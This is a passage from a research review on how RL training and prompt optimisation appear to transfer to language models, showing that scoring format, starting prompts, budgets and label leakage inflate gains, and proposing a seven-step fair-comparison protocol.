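Lyu compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each consisting of a model before and after RL. The average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when Lyu used the more flexible scoring script. By this measure, 82% of the gain came from a change of format. A separate estimate, made by having language models read a sample of the responses, was 77%. The share was only about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, because that base model already put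 its answers in the box when asked. Lyu generated new outputs and did not re-score any published result, but the finding strengthens the suspicion that format explains part of RL's apparent transfer in the experiments by Huan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues.

Models often learn the answer format first in reinforcement learning (RL). *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that for the first 15 steps of training on mathematics, a model rewarded only for the format of its answers improved as fast as one rewarded for correct answers, and then it stalled. Longer training with a reward for correctness can add real ability. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a scoring rule that ignored format.

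Optimised prompts can mislead in the same way. Giummarra and colleagues examined the 18 MATH-500 questions that DeepSeek got wrong with the seed prompt and right with GEPA's prompt. In 12 cases, the model had originally run out of space before giving a visible answer. In the other six, its original answer was correct but in a form that the scoring script rejected, such as "106" without a degree sign. They found no case where the new prompt had clearly corrected the mathematics. Users benefit when the model finishes its answers, but a prompt that raises the score by specifying one benchmark's notation may not help on a target with different notation.

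Prompt wording can also change how readily a model gives a particular answer. Marchenko and Somov wrote eleven versions of a seed prompt that differed only in the instruction for cases where the model was unsure. An edit like this can make a model flag more toxic comments, but also more harmless ones. On their English dataset, the edits and the optimised prompts changed the model's verdicts, but none significantly improved accuracy averaged over the two labels. A stricter prompt could have looked like an improvement if only the toxic comments caught were counted.

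### Unequal starts and budgets

The gain from rewriting a prompt depends heavily on the prompt it starts from. When Hu and Tang had Qwen3.5 4B rewrite a one-sentence instruction, its accuracy on question classification rose by 37 to 39 points. When they started from a competent instruction and used 16 questions to select among the rewrites, accuracy fell by 2.2 points, even though the optimisation loop's own score rose by 12.5. In a pilot on HotpotQA by Giummarra and colleagues, neither of the two optimisers improved on a hand-tuned prompt.

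A comparison can treat every prompt optimiser equally and still overstate what a user would gain. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) gave each method the same 250 calls, data and three random seeds. It also started every search from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The results are a fair guide to which method works better from that prompt, but they don't show how much any method would improve a prompt that already explains the task.

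Searches given the same number of calls can differ greatly in how many prompts they produce. In Hu and Tang's tests, GEPA with a budget of 2,250 calls built up a pool of 91 prompts when it had 16 validation questions, but only 9 when it had 256. Results also vary between runs, so *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the score of the prompt that happened to win from the average score a user could expect from repeating the whole search on the same budget. The average is more useful to someone choosing a method, but a paper that reports only its best run doesn't provide it.

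Labelled target data can enter a comparison unnoticed. Wei and colleagues used it to pick FLAN's best template, and Cheng and colleagues used scores on the test tasks to pick which version of each trained model to keep. Both choices let a model benefit from target labels without training its weights on the target, an advantage that a borrowed prompt may not have had. A difference in model size can also distort the result, as it did when researchers compared GPT-3 with much smaller fine-tuned models.

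### A protocol for comparing the three regimes

For the payroll company, or a researcher in a similar position, a fair test could go as follows.

1. Use the same instruction-tuned model throughout, with the same limits on reasoning and answer length. Start from a competent prompt that states the labelling rule and the required format.
2. Set aside at least 500 target questions for the final test, and keep similar questions on the same side of the split. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) did this by topic, using 500 test tasks whose topics the optimiser had never seen. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.3 per question, 500 questions give a margin of error of about 2.6 points.
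3. Run one comparison without any target labels, between the seed prompt, the prompt borrowed from the source and the source-trained weights. Then give every method the same target labels, say 100. Put them in the prompt, use them to write a new instruction, and continue training on them. Any labels used to choose a template, a prompt or a saved version of the model must come from the same 100.
4. Set a common budget in tokens or money, including validation and failed attempts. Repeat each search or training run at least three times and report the average and the spread, not the best run.
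5. Score all outputs with the same script, then again with one that accepts answers in other forms. Report how often each script finds no answer.
6. Test a change of domain and a change of task separately. Include some questions written after the model's training data was collected, or altered versions of familiar ones.
7. Report the transfer gain and the target regret from the untouched test questions, with margins of error, alongside the cost of finding and serving each solution.
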